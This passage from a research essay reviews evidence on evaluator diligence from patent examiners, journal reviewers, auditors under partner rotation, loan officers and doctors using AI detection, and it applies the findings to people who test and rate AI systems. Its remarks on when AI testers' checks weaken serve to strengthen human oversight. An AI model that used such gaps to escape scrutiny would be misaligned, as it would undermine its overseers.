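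The schedule has some logic, because skilled people should need less time. Frakes and Wasserman accept that proven examiners can work faster, but doubt that they can work twice as fast. In a policy proposal for The Hamilton Project, they recommended giving examiners more time, particularly at higher grades. Examiners also seem to be well motivated in general. *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* describes an economic model in which patent screening works relatively well, largely because of this motivation.

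The Patent Office deliberately cut the time examiners had for each case, while reviewers at the software firm in the previous section had less time because the number of cases had grown.

### Journal reviewers get slightly worse scores each year

Journal reviewers have no quotas. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, an editor scores every review from 1 to 5 for usefulness. A 3 is satisfactory, a 5 is "hard to improve", and the journal stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2 (Callaham and Tercier, 2007, *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*).

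In *Longitudinal Trends in the Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers*, Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief, and Charles McCulloch, a biostatistician, studied how editors' scores of reviews changed over 14 years. The data covered 14,808 reviews by 1,499 reviewers, scored by 84 editors (TFW, *The Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers*, 2010). Callaham and McCulloch estimated that 92 per cent of reviewers got worse. The typical decline was about 0.04 points a year (Davis, *That Certain Age*, 2011).

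The reviewers' scores declined very slowly. According to passages from the study quoted by Retraction Watch, a blog about withdrawn papers, the smallest change that matters to an editor is half a point. The average reviewer would take 12.5 years to fall that far. About 38 per cent would do so within ten years, and the worst reviewer in just over three. Reviewers with above-average scores declined about half as fast as those with below-average scores.

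The average score of the whole reviewer pool didn't fall, so an editor who watched only the average would have missed the decline in individual reviewers' scores. *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* (Reisz, 2010) reports that new reviewers started with higher scores than the people they replaced, then declined too.

The figure of 92 per cent shows that the group as a whole declined, but it is very little evidence of how many individuals did. The journal's researchers estimate these trends with mixed-effects models, which Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) describe in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* These models usually pull each person's estimated trend towards the group average, which is sensible when there is little data on each person, and here there were only about ten reviews per person. If ten reviews are spread evenly over five years, and a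 reviewer's scores vary by about 0.7 points from one review to the next, then even if everyone truly declined by 0.04 points a year, about four in ten would appear to improve by chance when judged on their own scores alone.

### Do worse scores mean worse judgement?

Earlier work at the journal gives some evidence that the scores reflect skill at finding faults. Callaham and other researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with flaws in it, and 124 reviewed it. Those with high scores on their ordinary reviews reported twice as many flaws as those with low scores, and the correlation between scores and flaws found was 0.53.

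That result compares different people, so it doesn't show that someone whose score drops has begun to miss more flaws. Editors value detail and clear explanation, but most reviewers say their reviews become shorter with experience and focus more on methods and larger issues. A senior scientist who correctly dismisses a bad article in three sentences may get a low score. Scores may therefore decline mainly because reviewers write less, rather than because they are right less often.

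### Luck, stricter editors and age

Some of the decline could come from how editors choose reviewers. The journal sends more articles to people with good scores, and a good first score is partly luck. Suppose that scores average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that lasting differences between reviewers account for 20 per cent of the variation, which is Callaham's earlier estimate. If editors never invite the lowest-scoring third again after a first review, the others will have averaged about 4.04 on that review but will average only 3.69 from then on, a drop of 0.35 points without any change in their work. For a reviewer who does ten reviews over five years, this drop alone would produce an apparent decline of 0.034 points a year, nearly all of the decline that Callaham and McCulloch found.

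The journal's actual policy was gentler than this. It moved weak reviewers down a tier but often kept using them, and a model that includes their scores can correct for some of the luck. Luck should also make scores drop early and then level off, so reviewers with short records should appear to decline fastest. Callaham and McCulloch found that the rate of decline was unrelated to how long someone had been reviewing. This is only weak evidence against luck, because their kind of model pulls the trends of reviewers with short records towards the average. Luck probably explains part of the decline, but the published figures can't show how much.

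Editors may also have become stricter. Callaham and McCulloch adjusted for differences in how editors score, which accounts for a harsh editor replacing a lenient one. It is harder to adjust for all editors gradually becoming stricter, because reviewers gain experience over the same period. Since the pool's average stayed flat, stricter scoring could explain the decline only if later recruits were better than earlier ones. Callaham and McCulloch accept that rising expectations may be part of the explanation. The Scholarly Kitchen's *An Old Age Problem Among Reviewers* (2009) adds that editors may score newcomers generously because they are new, or to encourage them to review again.

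Callaham and McCulloch mention mental decline with age as a possible cause of reviewers' worsening performance. An earlier finding seems to support this: *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) reports that in Callaham and Tercier's study of 306 experienced reviewers, being less than ten years out of training was one of only two predictors of better reviews. But mid-career reviewers may also have less time, or their knowledge may be out of date. If ageing were the main cause, one would expect people who had been reviewing for longer to be declining faster, and they weren't.

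Callaham thinks motivation is the main issue. In a comment on Retraction Watch, he wrote that he still reviews occasionally but no longer explains his concerns in as much detail, because he has too many other obligations. He also agreed that senior scientists often pass reviews to junior colleagues. The journal asks reviewers to get permission for this but rarely receives a request, so some reviewers' scores are probably for reviews that somebody else wrote.

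If Callaham is right, reviewers also have less time for each review as their careers advance, but they set that limit themselves. A professor with a laboratory to run and grants to win gets about as much credit for a review as a new doctor does, and the review takes time from work that matters more. Holmström's model would instead explain the decline by newcomers having more to gain from impressing an editor. But when ability is fixed, the model predicts that effort falls fastest at the start of a career, and the journal's records don't show that pattern.

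### Mentoring didn't help

If new reviewers lacked skill, guidance from a good reviewer might help them. Houry and colleagues tested this on everyone who joined the journal's pool between April 2006 and October 2010. They randomly assigned newcomers to receive either the usual written materials alone or the materials and a mentor from the top 5 per cent of reviewers. The mentor also reviewed each of the newcomer's first three articles and discussed it with them by email or telephone. The analysis covered 24 mentored reviewers, 22 others and 490 reviews.

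Over the first three reviews, mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 and the others 3.4. The mentored reviewers' scores later fell at least as fast as the others'. The interval printed for the others' trend, −0.644 to −0.185, isn't centred on the estimate of −0.229. The upper limit was probably meant to be +0.185, in which case the others' decline could be due to chance. Science News' *Peer review* reported interim results in 2009, when 17 mentored reviewers had scored about a point higher than 15 others in their first year, but the gap had closed by the second.

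The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The difference of 0.1 points has a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6, which includes the half-point change that matters to editors. Participants contacted their mentors fewer than three times on average, and nobody checked what they discussed. The trial also provides little evidence about effort, because advice on writing a better review doesn't give a busy reviewer more time or more reason to spend it on reviewing.

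### What carries over to AI evaluation

The effect of the time budget should carry over best to testers who search for dangerous behaviour. Like a patent examiner, a tester who finds nothing in the time available will usually have to approve the system, so cutting the time makes approval more likely. A rater who chooses the better of two chatbot answers has no default verdict. With less time, she will probably make more mistakes, but they needn't favour approval.

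Journal reviewers are most like programmers who review an AI agent's code alongside their own work. Both fit the checking around tasks that do more for their careers, and they give up more by checking as those other tasks become more valuable. Someone who rates answers full-time for an hourly wage doesn't have this conflict, although a rater paid by the task can earn more by hurrying.

Neither record provides much evidence about rapid repetition. A journal reviewer did about ten reviews for *Annals* over several years, and an average patent examiner in Frakes and Wasserman's data decided about 155 applications in up to eleven years. A rater can judge 155 answers in a few days. If repetition dulls attention, it could do so among raters long before any of the changes seen in these records would appear.

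The gains from experience may not carry over to AI testing either. The Patent Office's schedule of hours has barely changed since 1976, and an examiner can spend years in one technical field learning where to find the prior art. AI testers face new systems every few months, so what they learned about the last one may be of little use, leaving nothing to offset a cut in hours.

An organisation that employs AI evaluators could better judge whether they need more time by recording how much time it allows for each case and how much they use. If they use all of it and still miss faults that a second evaluator finds with more time, they probably need more. If they regularly finish early and miss faults they could have found in the time left, allowing more time is unlikely to help.

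## Does a long relationship with one client make an auditor less careful?

A financial auditor checks the same company's accounts every year and is paid by that company, whereas patent examiners and journal reviewers mostly judge work by many different people. If closeness to a client makes evaluators careless, auditing is the obvious place to look for evidence.

### Friendship, fees and knowledge

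Critics of long relationships between auditors and clients often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, writes that Enron's auditors from Arthur Andersen had permanent offices at its headquarters, took part in company events and went on ski trips with its staff. An auditor this close to a client can make mistakes without being dishonest, because people who want to please a client tend to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour.

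Auditors also face financial pressure, because a firm that upsets a client may lose its fee for every later year. Andersen took one of its partners, Carl Bass, off the Enron audit, and *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) gives this as an example of what can happen to a partner who challenges a client's accounting.

Repetition may also make auditors less attentive, as it may people who review AI agents' code. An auditor who has found nothing wrong with the stock count for six years can easily justify skimming it in the seventh. The client's managers also learn which areas the auditor neglects. Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, note that managers could use those areas to manipulate profits.

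The opposing view is that an auditor has to know a complicated company to audit it well. A newcomer doesn't know which subsidiary always reports late or which of the finance director's estimates have turned out too hopeful, so they have to rely more on what managers say. Biswas and colleagues cite interviews in which American audit partners said they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. If so, when a company often replaces its auditor, someone who is still learning would do much of the checking.

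Both views could be right at different times. Winn cites research by Chi and Huang in which audit quality rose over a partner's first five years with a client and then fell.

### The firm and the partner

Every audit has a lead partner, the senior member of the audit firm who runs it and answers for the result. American law makes lead partners leave a client after five years and stay away for another five, but their firm can keep the client for decades. The European Union makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow extensions. American regulators considered a similar rule, but in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid it.

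A new partner from the same firm has no old friendships with the client's managers, but the firm still wants the fee. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) reports that the European Commission used this argument to support its rule requiring companies to change audit firms. Changing the firm removes the friendships and the established fee, but it also removes the team that knows the client. We therefore can't infer much about the effects of a firm's long tenure from evidence that a partner's long tenure does harm, or the reverse.

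### Quality over a partner's five years

Until 2017, American audit reports didn't name the lead partner, so outsiders couldn't study partner tenure directly. Gipper and colleagues obtained confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 listed companies and the six large firms that audited them. The data covered 17,903 yearly audits from 2008 to 2014 and 3,852 changes of partner.

The research used several measures of audit quality. One was the size of accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates rather than cash, such as a guess at how many customers won't pay. Unusually large accruals can be a sign of manipulation. Another measure was restatements, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. PCAOB inspectors also examined some of the audits and recorded whether the auditor had done enough work to support the opinion.

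| Measure | Average | Change with each year of the partner's tenure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals as a share of the company's assets | 8.0% | −0.02 |
| Accounts that later needed restating | 17.2% | −0.1 |
| Company announced a restatement of earlier accounts | 5.9% | −0.5 |
| Auditor had warned of weak controls (only accounts later restated) | 10.2% | −0.3 |
| PCAOB inspectors found the audit deficient | 34.2% | +0.6 |
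| Audit firm's own inspectors found a fault | 26.1% | +0.1 |

Only the change in announced restatements is statistically significant. Restatements are announced after someone finds an old mistake, so a higher rate early in a partner's term suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed. On the other measures, Gipper and colleagues found no sign that partners' work gets better or worse over five years.

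Fees and hours did change over a partner's term. The next table compares each year with the third year, and its fee column adjusts for hours worked.

| Year of the partner's term | Audit fee | Total audit hours | Lead partner's own hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4% | +2.3% | +3.3% |
| 2 | −0.4% | +1.0% | +1.6% |
| 4 | +0.8% | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| 5 | +0.7% | +0.4% | −15.4% |

Clients seem to use the arrival of a new partner to bargain for a discount on the audit fee, which the firm later recovers. The discount appears mainly in cities where audit firms compete hard for business.

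### Efficient, careless or badly measured?

The team's total hours in the fifth year are only about 2 per cent below those in the first. The median lead partner spends 293 hours a year on an audit that takes the whole team about 6,500, so a 15 per cent cut in the partner's time is about 45 hours, too small a share of the total for anyone to expect a visible change in the accounts. These tables therefore don't prove that experienced partners do the same job in less time, and they can't show whether a large fall in effort would be harmless.

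The timing doesn't look like learning either. People usually learn fastest at the start, but lead partners' hours fall by about 3 per cent over the first two years and by 15 per cent over the last two. The handover to the next partner is a better explanation, because audit firms often have that partner shadow the outgoing one. If nobody had replaced the lead partner's missing hours, total partner hours should have fallen by about 12 per cent between the third year and the fifth. Instead, they rose by about 2.5 per cent.

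Gipper and colleagues infer shadowing only at large clients, because the partners' combined hours rose only there. But at small clients the combined hours stayed flat while the lead partner's fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that other partners worked more hours there too. The comparison is rough, since the records cover all partners' hours up to 2011 and the lead partner's hours alone only from 2012.

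The quality measures all have weaknesses. Accruals depend mostly on the client's business and its managers' choices. A restatement happens only if somebody finds the error, so a careless auditor's mistakes go unrecorded if the successor is also careless. The inspections come closest to measuring diligence, because inspectors look at the work itself. But they covered only 1,560 of the audits, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points in the deficiency rate over a partner's term to a rise of about 9.

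The audit firms' internal inspections also show a possible decline in care. Inspectors found major faults in 8.8 per cent of the audits they examined, and these faults became 0.8 percentage points more common with each year of tenure. That could easily be chance (the p-value is 0.09), and Gipper and colleagues are cautious about it because their other measures show no decline. So the American data are good evidence against a collapse in care within five years, but they don't rule out a moderate decline.

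Firms also remove some partners early. About 38 per cent of partner changes within a firm came before the five-year limit. When retirement, promotion or a move didn't explain an early change, PCAOB inspectors were 15.5 percentage points more likely to report a severe deficiency in the year before it. Early departures could make long-serving partners look better than they would if everyone stayed, though allowing for the years around them didn't materially change the main results.

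The early departures also suggest that career incentives work inside audit firms. Investors didn't know which partner had led a bad audit, but the partner's colleagues did. Fama expected the labour market to penalise people for poor work, and here the audit firm seems to impose part of that penalty.

### Australian partners who could stay longer

Researchers can't study the effects of ten years with one client where partners must leave after five. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, used Australian data from before the country limited partners' terms. Among companies in financial distress, they found that partners with long tenure were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that the company may not survive. There was also some evidence that these partners' clients more often narrowly beat their earnings targets, which can mean that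 managers adjusted the profit to reach the target. Abnormal accruals showed no relation to tenure.

Biswas and colleagues, who include Carey, say that "long" in that study meant more than seven years and that the decline occurred only among auditors outside the six largest firms. Their own study covers 25,756 yearly audits in Australia between 2004 and 2023, when the limit was five years. They found no change in the quality of accruals over a partner's term after a mandatory change of partner, including at smaller audit firms.

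The newer study measures only accruals, on which Carey and Simnett also found no effect of long tenure. It therefore does not establish that five years is too short for familiarity to do harm even at a small firm. A partner might become reluctant to issue going-concern warnings within that time without this showing in accruals. Ryken, Radich and Fargher found in *Audit partner rotation* that mandatory rules made long partner tenures much rarer, so the original test is now hard to repeat.

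The Australian result may reflect worse judgement rather than less effort. A going-concern warning can scare off a company's lenders, so a partner who knows the managers well may do every test properly and still be unable to bring herself to issue one.

### Firms that keep the same client

Most studies of audit firms, rather than individual partners, find that longer tenure goes with better accounts. Singer and Zhang doubt that the tenure is the cause. Companies with bad accounts quarrel with their auditors and replace them more often, so bad accounts would be more common in short relationships even if experience with a client made no difference.

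To get around this, they studied only companies that eventually restated their accounts. They measured how long the audit firm had worked for the company when the misstatement began, and then how long the misstatement lasted. Tenure was already fixed by then, so the misstatement's duration can't have affected it. Each additional year of tenure prolonged a misstatement by about 2 per cent during a firm's first ten years, and after that there was no clear effect. An error that would otherwise have lasted two years would last about two weeks longer for each of those years of tenure.

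Singer and Zhang also compared companies that had to find a new auditor when Andersen collapsed in 2002 with similar companies that kept theirs. Misstatements that had begun before the collapse ended sooner at the former Andersen clients, which suggests that a new firm notices problems that the old one had stopped noticing. However, firms that took over Andersen clients in 2002 had special reasons to check the books, so an ordinary change of auditor might achieve less.

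Bell, Causholli and Knechel studied an international audit firm's own quality reviews of 265 American audits, according to a summary from the University of Kentucky. First-year audits were more likely to get low ratings. For public companies, quality then rose slowly and took more than 13 years to become significantly better than in the first year. For private companies, it rose quickly after the first year but later declined, and with very long tenure it was no better than at the start. Higher fees for non-audit services were associated with better audits of public clients and worse audits of private ones.

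One explanation is that regulators, investors and the threat of lawsuits keep auditors of public companies careful, while a private company's auditor answers to fewer people. If so, long familiarity with a client and dependence on its fees would do harm mainly where outsiders pay little attention. This fits the Australian finding about smaller audit firms, if outsiders watched those firms less closely. But it is only a plausible reading of two quite different studies, and dividing 265 audits by type of client and length of tenure leaves few in each group.

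The rising audit quality for public clients is harder to reconcile with Singer and Zhang's finding of slower discoveries, but the studies may be measuring different things. An audit firm can follow its procedures better every year, and earn high marks from its own reviewers, while failing to question the same wrong assumption about a client.

### The year before a handover

Supporters of rotation hope that partners will take more care if they know a successor will soon read their files. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested the opposite might happen. In testimony that Winn quotes, he imagined an auditor who knows too little to find the problems in the first two years and no longer cares in the last one or two.

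Winn tested this in an experiment with 98 auditors, most of them partners, from two of the four largest firms and one regional firm. They divided a year's working time among a small client, a large client and a future client. In the scenario, they had spent 1,440 hours on the large client the previous year. Winn told some that they would have to leave that client next year and others that they would stay. Winn also told some that a PCAOB inspection of the audit was likely and others that it was unlikely. The analysis covered 85 auditors, excluding a few outliers and people who had misread the instructions.

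| Average change in hours planned for the large client | Staying | Leaving next year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection unlikely | −28 | −62 |
| Inspection likely | +41 | −7 |

Auditors who were about to leave planned to cut 62 hours, but those who were staying also planned to cut 28. The prospect of leaving therefore accounts for 34 hours, or about 2 per cent of the previous year's time. A likely inspection raised planned hours by roughly the same amount in both groups, 70 for those who were staying and 55 for those who were leaving. The increase offset most of the departing auditors' cut.

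The departing auditors also planned to spend 22 more hours on documentation, 30 fewer on reporting and reviewing the financial statements, and 19 fewer on talking with the client's managers. Documentation is the easiest part of the work for a successor or an inspector to see. It was also the only activity that got significantly more hours when an inspection was likely, so some of the added effort may have made the audit look better without improving it. The time the departing auditors saved went largely to the future client.

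Participants in Winn's experiment planned to work less before handing over a client, but when asked how real partners behave, they said partners work slightly harder. The experiment also recorded only plans, and it gave participants a future client on whom they could usefully spend spare hours. The lead partners in Gipper's data did cut their hours in the fifth year, but in real firms the incoming partner can make up those hours, which wasn't possible in the experiment.

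Winn also gave the auditors a dispute over bad debts. The audit team thought the client had understated them by $500,000, and the client's finance chief opposed any correction. The size of the correction that auditors proposed didn't depend on whether they were leaving or expected an inspection. But the case presented $500,000 as the most likely answer and most auditors stayed near it, so the dispute was a weak test of courage.

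Evidence from actual rotations is also mixed. Winn cites Korean research in which audit hours fell in the three years before a mandatory change of firm. Korean law also prevented clients from dismissing a new auditor for three years, which could have lowered effort by itself. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to partners wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a successor finding the mistakes. Winn suggests instead that partners may expect more government inspections around a handover. Chinese audit reports also name the partners, so the partners have more to lose.

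### Why loan officers became more candid

A bank's loan officer evaluates how likely her borrowers are to repay, but she has an interest in the verdict because a borrower in trouble makes her look like a poor judge. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a commercial bank that routinely moved officers to new borrowers. When an officer expected to be replaced, her reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. The bank's lending decisions also depended more on officers' reports.

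In a 2008 draft, Hertzberg and colleagues explain that admitting bad news hurts a loan officer's career less than having a successor expose it. An officer who stays can hope that the borrower recovers before anyone notices, but one who is leaving knows that a successor with no reason to protect her will soon read the file.

The same fear doesn't make a departing auditor work harder, and an invented example shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose an officer loses 2 units of reputation if she admits a problem and 5 if someone else exposes it. If she is staying and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, she loses 1 unit on average by keeping quiet, so she says nothing. If a successor is taking over, the chance rises to 80 per cent and the average loss to 4 units, so she reports the problem.

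Suppose an auditor is considering another week of testing, which she counts as a loss of 3. If she stays with the client, what she learns will save her 2 next year. The testing also reduces her chance of being blamed for a missed fault by 30 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 if she counts blame as a loss of 5. The total benefit is 3.5, more than the loss of 3, so she does the work. If she is leaving, the saving of 2 goes to her successor. Even if the testing reduces her chance of blame by 40 points because a successor will scrutinize her work, that is worth only 2, so she skips it.

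The officer already has the information and only has to decide whether to share it, whereas the auditor would have to work to get it, and much of the benefit would go to someone else. An employer also can't easily tell an error that a departing auditor should have found from one that nobody could have found.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, make a similar distinction for loan officers. Rotation keeps officers diligent when the bank has hard information, meaning facts it can verify, because successors then have reason to investigate the loans they inherit and the bank can see who was at fault. When information is soft, such as an impression of a borrower's character, the officer and the successor can each blame the other, and officers slack. In the auditor's example, if records were good enough that testing reduced her chance of blame by 70 percentage points,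 the testing would be worth 3.5 to her, and she would do it even though she was leaving.

### What a change of auditor costs

Replacing a partner adds fairly little work on average, about 2 per cent more hours for the team in the first year. Replacing several senior members of the team at once is riskier. In Gipper's data, companies whose team had changed were more likely to announce a correction to old accounts, but also more likely to publish new accounts that later needed one.

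Changing the audit firm has much greater drawbacks than changing only the partner. Compared with other audits in the first year of a partner's term, those by a newly hired firm took about 10 per cent more hours and earned about 14 per cent less in fees. PCAOB inspectors were about 11 percentage points more likely to find them deficient. But when a client's accounts later proved wrong, a new firm was about 16 percentage points more likely to have warned of weak controls. Companies often change auditors because something has gone wrong, so a mandatory change might have different effects.

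These drawbacks are a reason not to use short terms as a general remedy for carelessness, even if they help in Marinovic and Szydlowski's model, where newcomers have nothing to learn. The evidence better supports limiting very long relationships, especially where few outsiders examine the work. A limit also has to keep people away for long enough. Winn cites research on China, where partners could return to a client after two years and up to 46 per cent did.

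For AI evaluators, how much rotation encourages care would depend on how much of their work a successor can check. If a tester leaves full records and the developer keeps the old model available, the next tester can repeat the attacks and try ones the first left out. If the developer has replaced the model by then, a fault the successor finds may be new, so nobody can fairly blame the first tester for missing it. A successor would also have trouble checking an auditor's verdict that rests on private conversations about a company's safety culture.

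## Can growing skill make up for falling effort?

An evaluator who spends less time on each case may need less time, because practice has taught her where faults tend to be. Her chance of finding a fault depends on both effort and skill, so more skill can make up for less effort. Whether it does so over a career depends on how fast each changes and whether what she learned from old systems still helps with new ones.

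### How much skill it would take

Suppose that an evaluator's chance of finding a fault is

1 − exp(−skill × effort).

An evaluator who makes no effort finds no faults, and she finds fewer faults with each extra unit of effort than with the one before. Doubling her skill helps exactly as much as doubling her effort. The effort levels in the table come from Holmström's model with fixed ability, and skill starts at 1.

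| Period | Effort | Faults found if skill stays at 1 | Faults found if skill grows 5% a period | Skill needed to keep finding 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 79% | 79% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 55% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 41% | 56% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 28% | 56% | 4.8 |

To keep finding 79 per cent of faults, she would have to improve her skill by about 18 per cent a period until period 5, 9 per cent until period 10, and 5 per cent after that. If her skill instead grows by a steady 5 per cent a period, the share she finds drops to 56 per cent by period 10. It then roughly levels off, because her effort is no longer falling faster than her skill is rising.

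People usually learn fastest at the beginning, which helps. If her skill doubles by period 5 and then stops growing, she finds 80 per cent of faults in period 5. But she finds only 65 per cent in period 10 and 48 per cent in period 20, because her effort keeps falling after she stops learning.

These numbers are only an illustration and don't come from Holmström's model. In his main model, effort adds to ability instead of multiplying it, ability doesn't grow with practice, and a unit of effort doesn't correspond to any number of hours. The formula also overstates what skill can do, because it lets skill replace any amount of effort. In practice, an evaluator who reads only the first half of each answer will miss every fault in the second half, however skilled she is.

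### What experience adds in medicine

Doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays) do work much like an evaluator's, and researchers can test them on films with known diagnoses. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 films, about 30 of which came from women with cancer. The 21 who routinely read mammograms caught 85 per cent of the cancers, and the seven who didn't caught 84 per cent. The routine readers raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 66 per cent of the women without cancer, compared with 56 per cent for the other group.

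This is a real difference in skill. Anyone can raise fewer false alarms by flagging fewer films, but the routine readers did it without missing more cancers. A measure that counted only missed cancers would have shown no benefit from experience. In both groups, though, the share of cancers caught ranged from 63 per cent for the weakest reader to 97 per cent for the best, so individuals differed far more than the groups did.

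A pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, compared readers by years of experience and weekly caseload. Radiologists with up to ten years of experience caught 72 per cent of the abnormal cases, while trainees caught 53 per cent. No other difference between the experience groups was statistically significant, which would fit a skill that people learn early. Radiologists who read 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared 59 per cent of normal cases, compared with 75 per cent for those who read 20 or fewer. That is the opposite of what the larger group of 28 radiologists would suggest. The pilot made many comparisons, so one or two of its results may be due to chance.

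Volume is also hard to separate from tiredness. In *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023) tested 22 British radiographers on 60 cases. The share of cancers the radiographers caught varied with their years in the role and weekly volume, but also with how long they usually read in one session.

People probably try hard when they know they are being tested, so these results reflect readers' ability more than how carefully they usually work. The results also compare different people at one time. A patent examiner's record over many years comes closer to showing how practice affects one person, and examiners whose hours stayed the same did eventually become stricter.

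Among doctors in general, those with more experience tend to give worse care. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 59 articles, containing 62 separate evaluations, that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their work.

| What happened as experience increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Performance fell on every outcome | 32 |
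| Performance fell on some outcomes and didn't change on others | 13 |
| Performance rose, then fell | 2 |
| No association | 13 |
| Performance rose on some or all outcomes | 2 |

The evidence is strongest for knowledge and weaker for patients' health. All 12 studies of knowledge found that more experienced doctors knew less, but three of the seven studies of health outcomes found no effect. The strongest of those seven covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for every year since the doctor had graduated. That estimate is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it is fairly uncertain.

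Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn their methods in training and don't update them regularly. In one study of heart attack treatments, doctors under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. The older doctors could have been as careful as ever and forgotten nothing, because some of what they had learned was out of date.

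The review has several weaknesses as evidence about skill over a career. Most of its studies compared older doctors with younger ones at a single point in time, and doctors trained before medicine adopted systematic reviews of evidence may always have worked differently. Researchers who found no effect of age may not have reported that result. Many of the studies measured whether doctors followed guidelines, which favours recent graduates. Choudhry and colleagues say that nobody had rigorously tested whether older doctors are better at diagnosis or at complex cases. Those are the abilities that matter most to someone looking for faults that no checklist mentions.

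### Leaving the looking to a machine

Skill can also weaken when a person stops using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Commercial AI systems can now mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors who get used to these marks might become worse at finding growths without them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in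 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5, and a drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

At the same time, Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have caused the drop. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits.

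Another reason for caution is that the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of the examinations done with AI, less than the 28.4 per cent they had managed earlier without it. That difference could be chance, but busier doctors or new patients with fewer adenomas could explain a lower rate both with and without AI. So could doctors becoming less attentive whether the system was on or off.

The fall was uneven too. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, a drop that could easily be chance. It also fell most at the centres where it had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

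The additional adenomas missed in the second period may also have been the less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, and the doctors found more cancers in the second period (eight, up from six) despite doing fewer examinations.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or put in less effort, because it didn't record how long they spent looking. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths, which suggests they were waiting for the marks instead of searching. In another, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Both are lapses of attention, which people can correct much faster than they can regain a lost skill.

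In a published reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have been applying their skill elsewhere. A doctor who can rely on a machine to spot growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. That would be sensible as long as the machine is on and working. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular work with the system off so that doctors keep their ability to detect growths unaided. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

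### What happened when the machine was gone

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

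| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards they did about as well as before, once the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, because three of them did very few in the last phase. That comparison didn't adjust for differences between patients, who tended to be older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. But the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a final rate as low as about 23 per cent, which would be a drop of roughly 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

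Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the researchers took their measurements at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. If the Polish doctors had merely got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps, the habit might disappear once the marks stopped. The measures also differ, since the Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses.

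A Japanese study suggests the same conclusion as the Norwegian one. Its researchers write in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that doctors who were good at finding growths kept up their improved performance in later examinations without AI, and may have learned from the AI. But the study lasted three years, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

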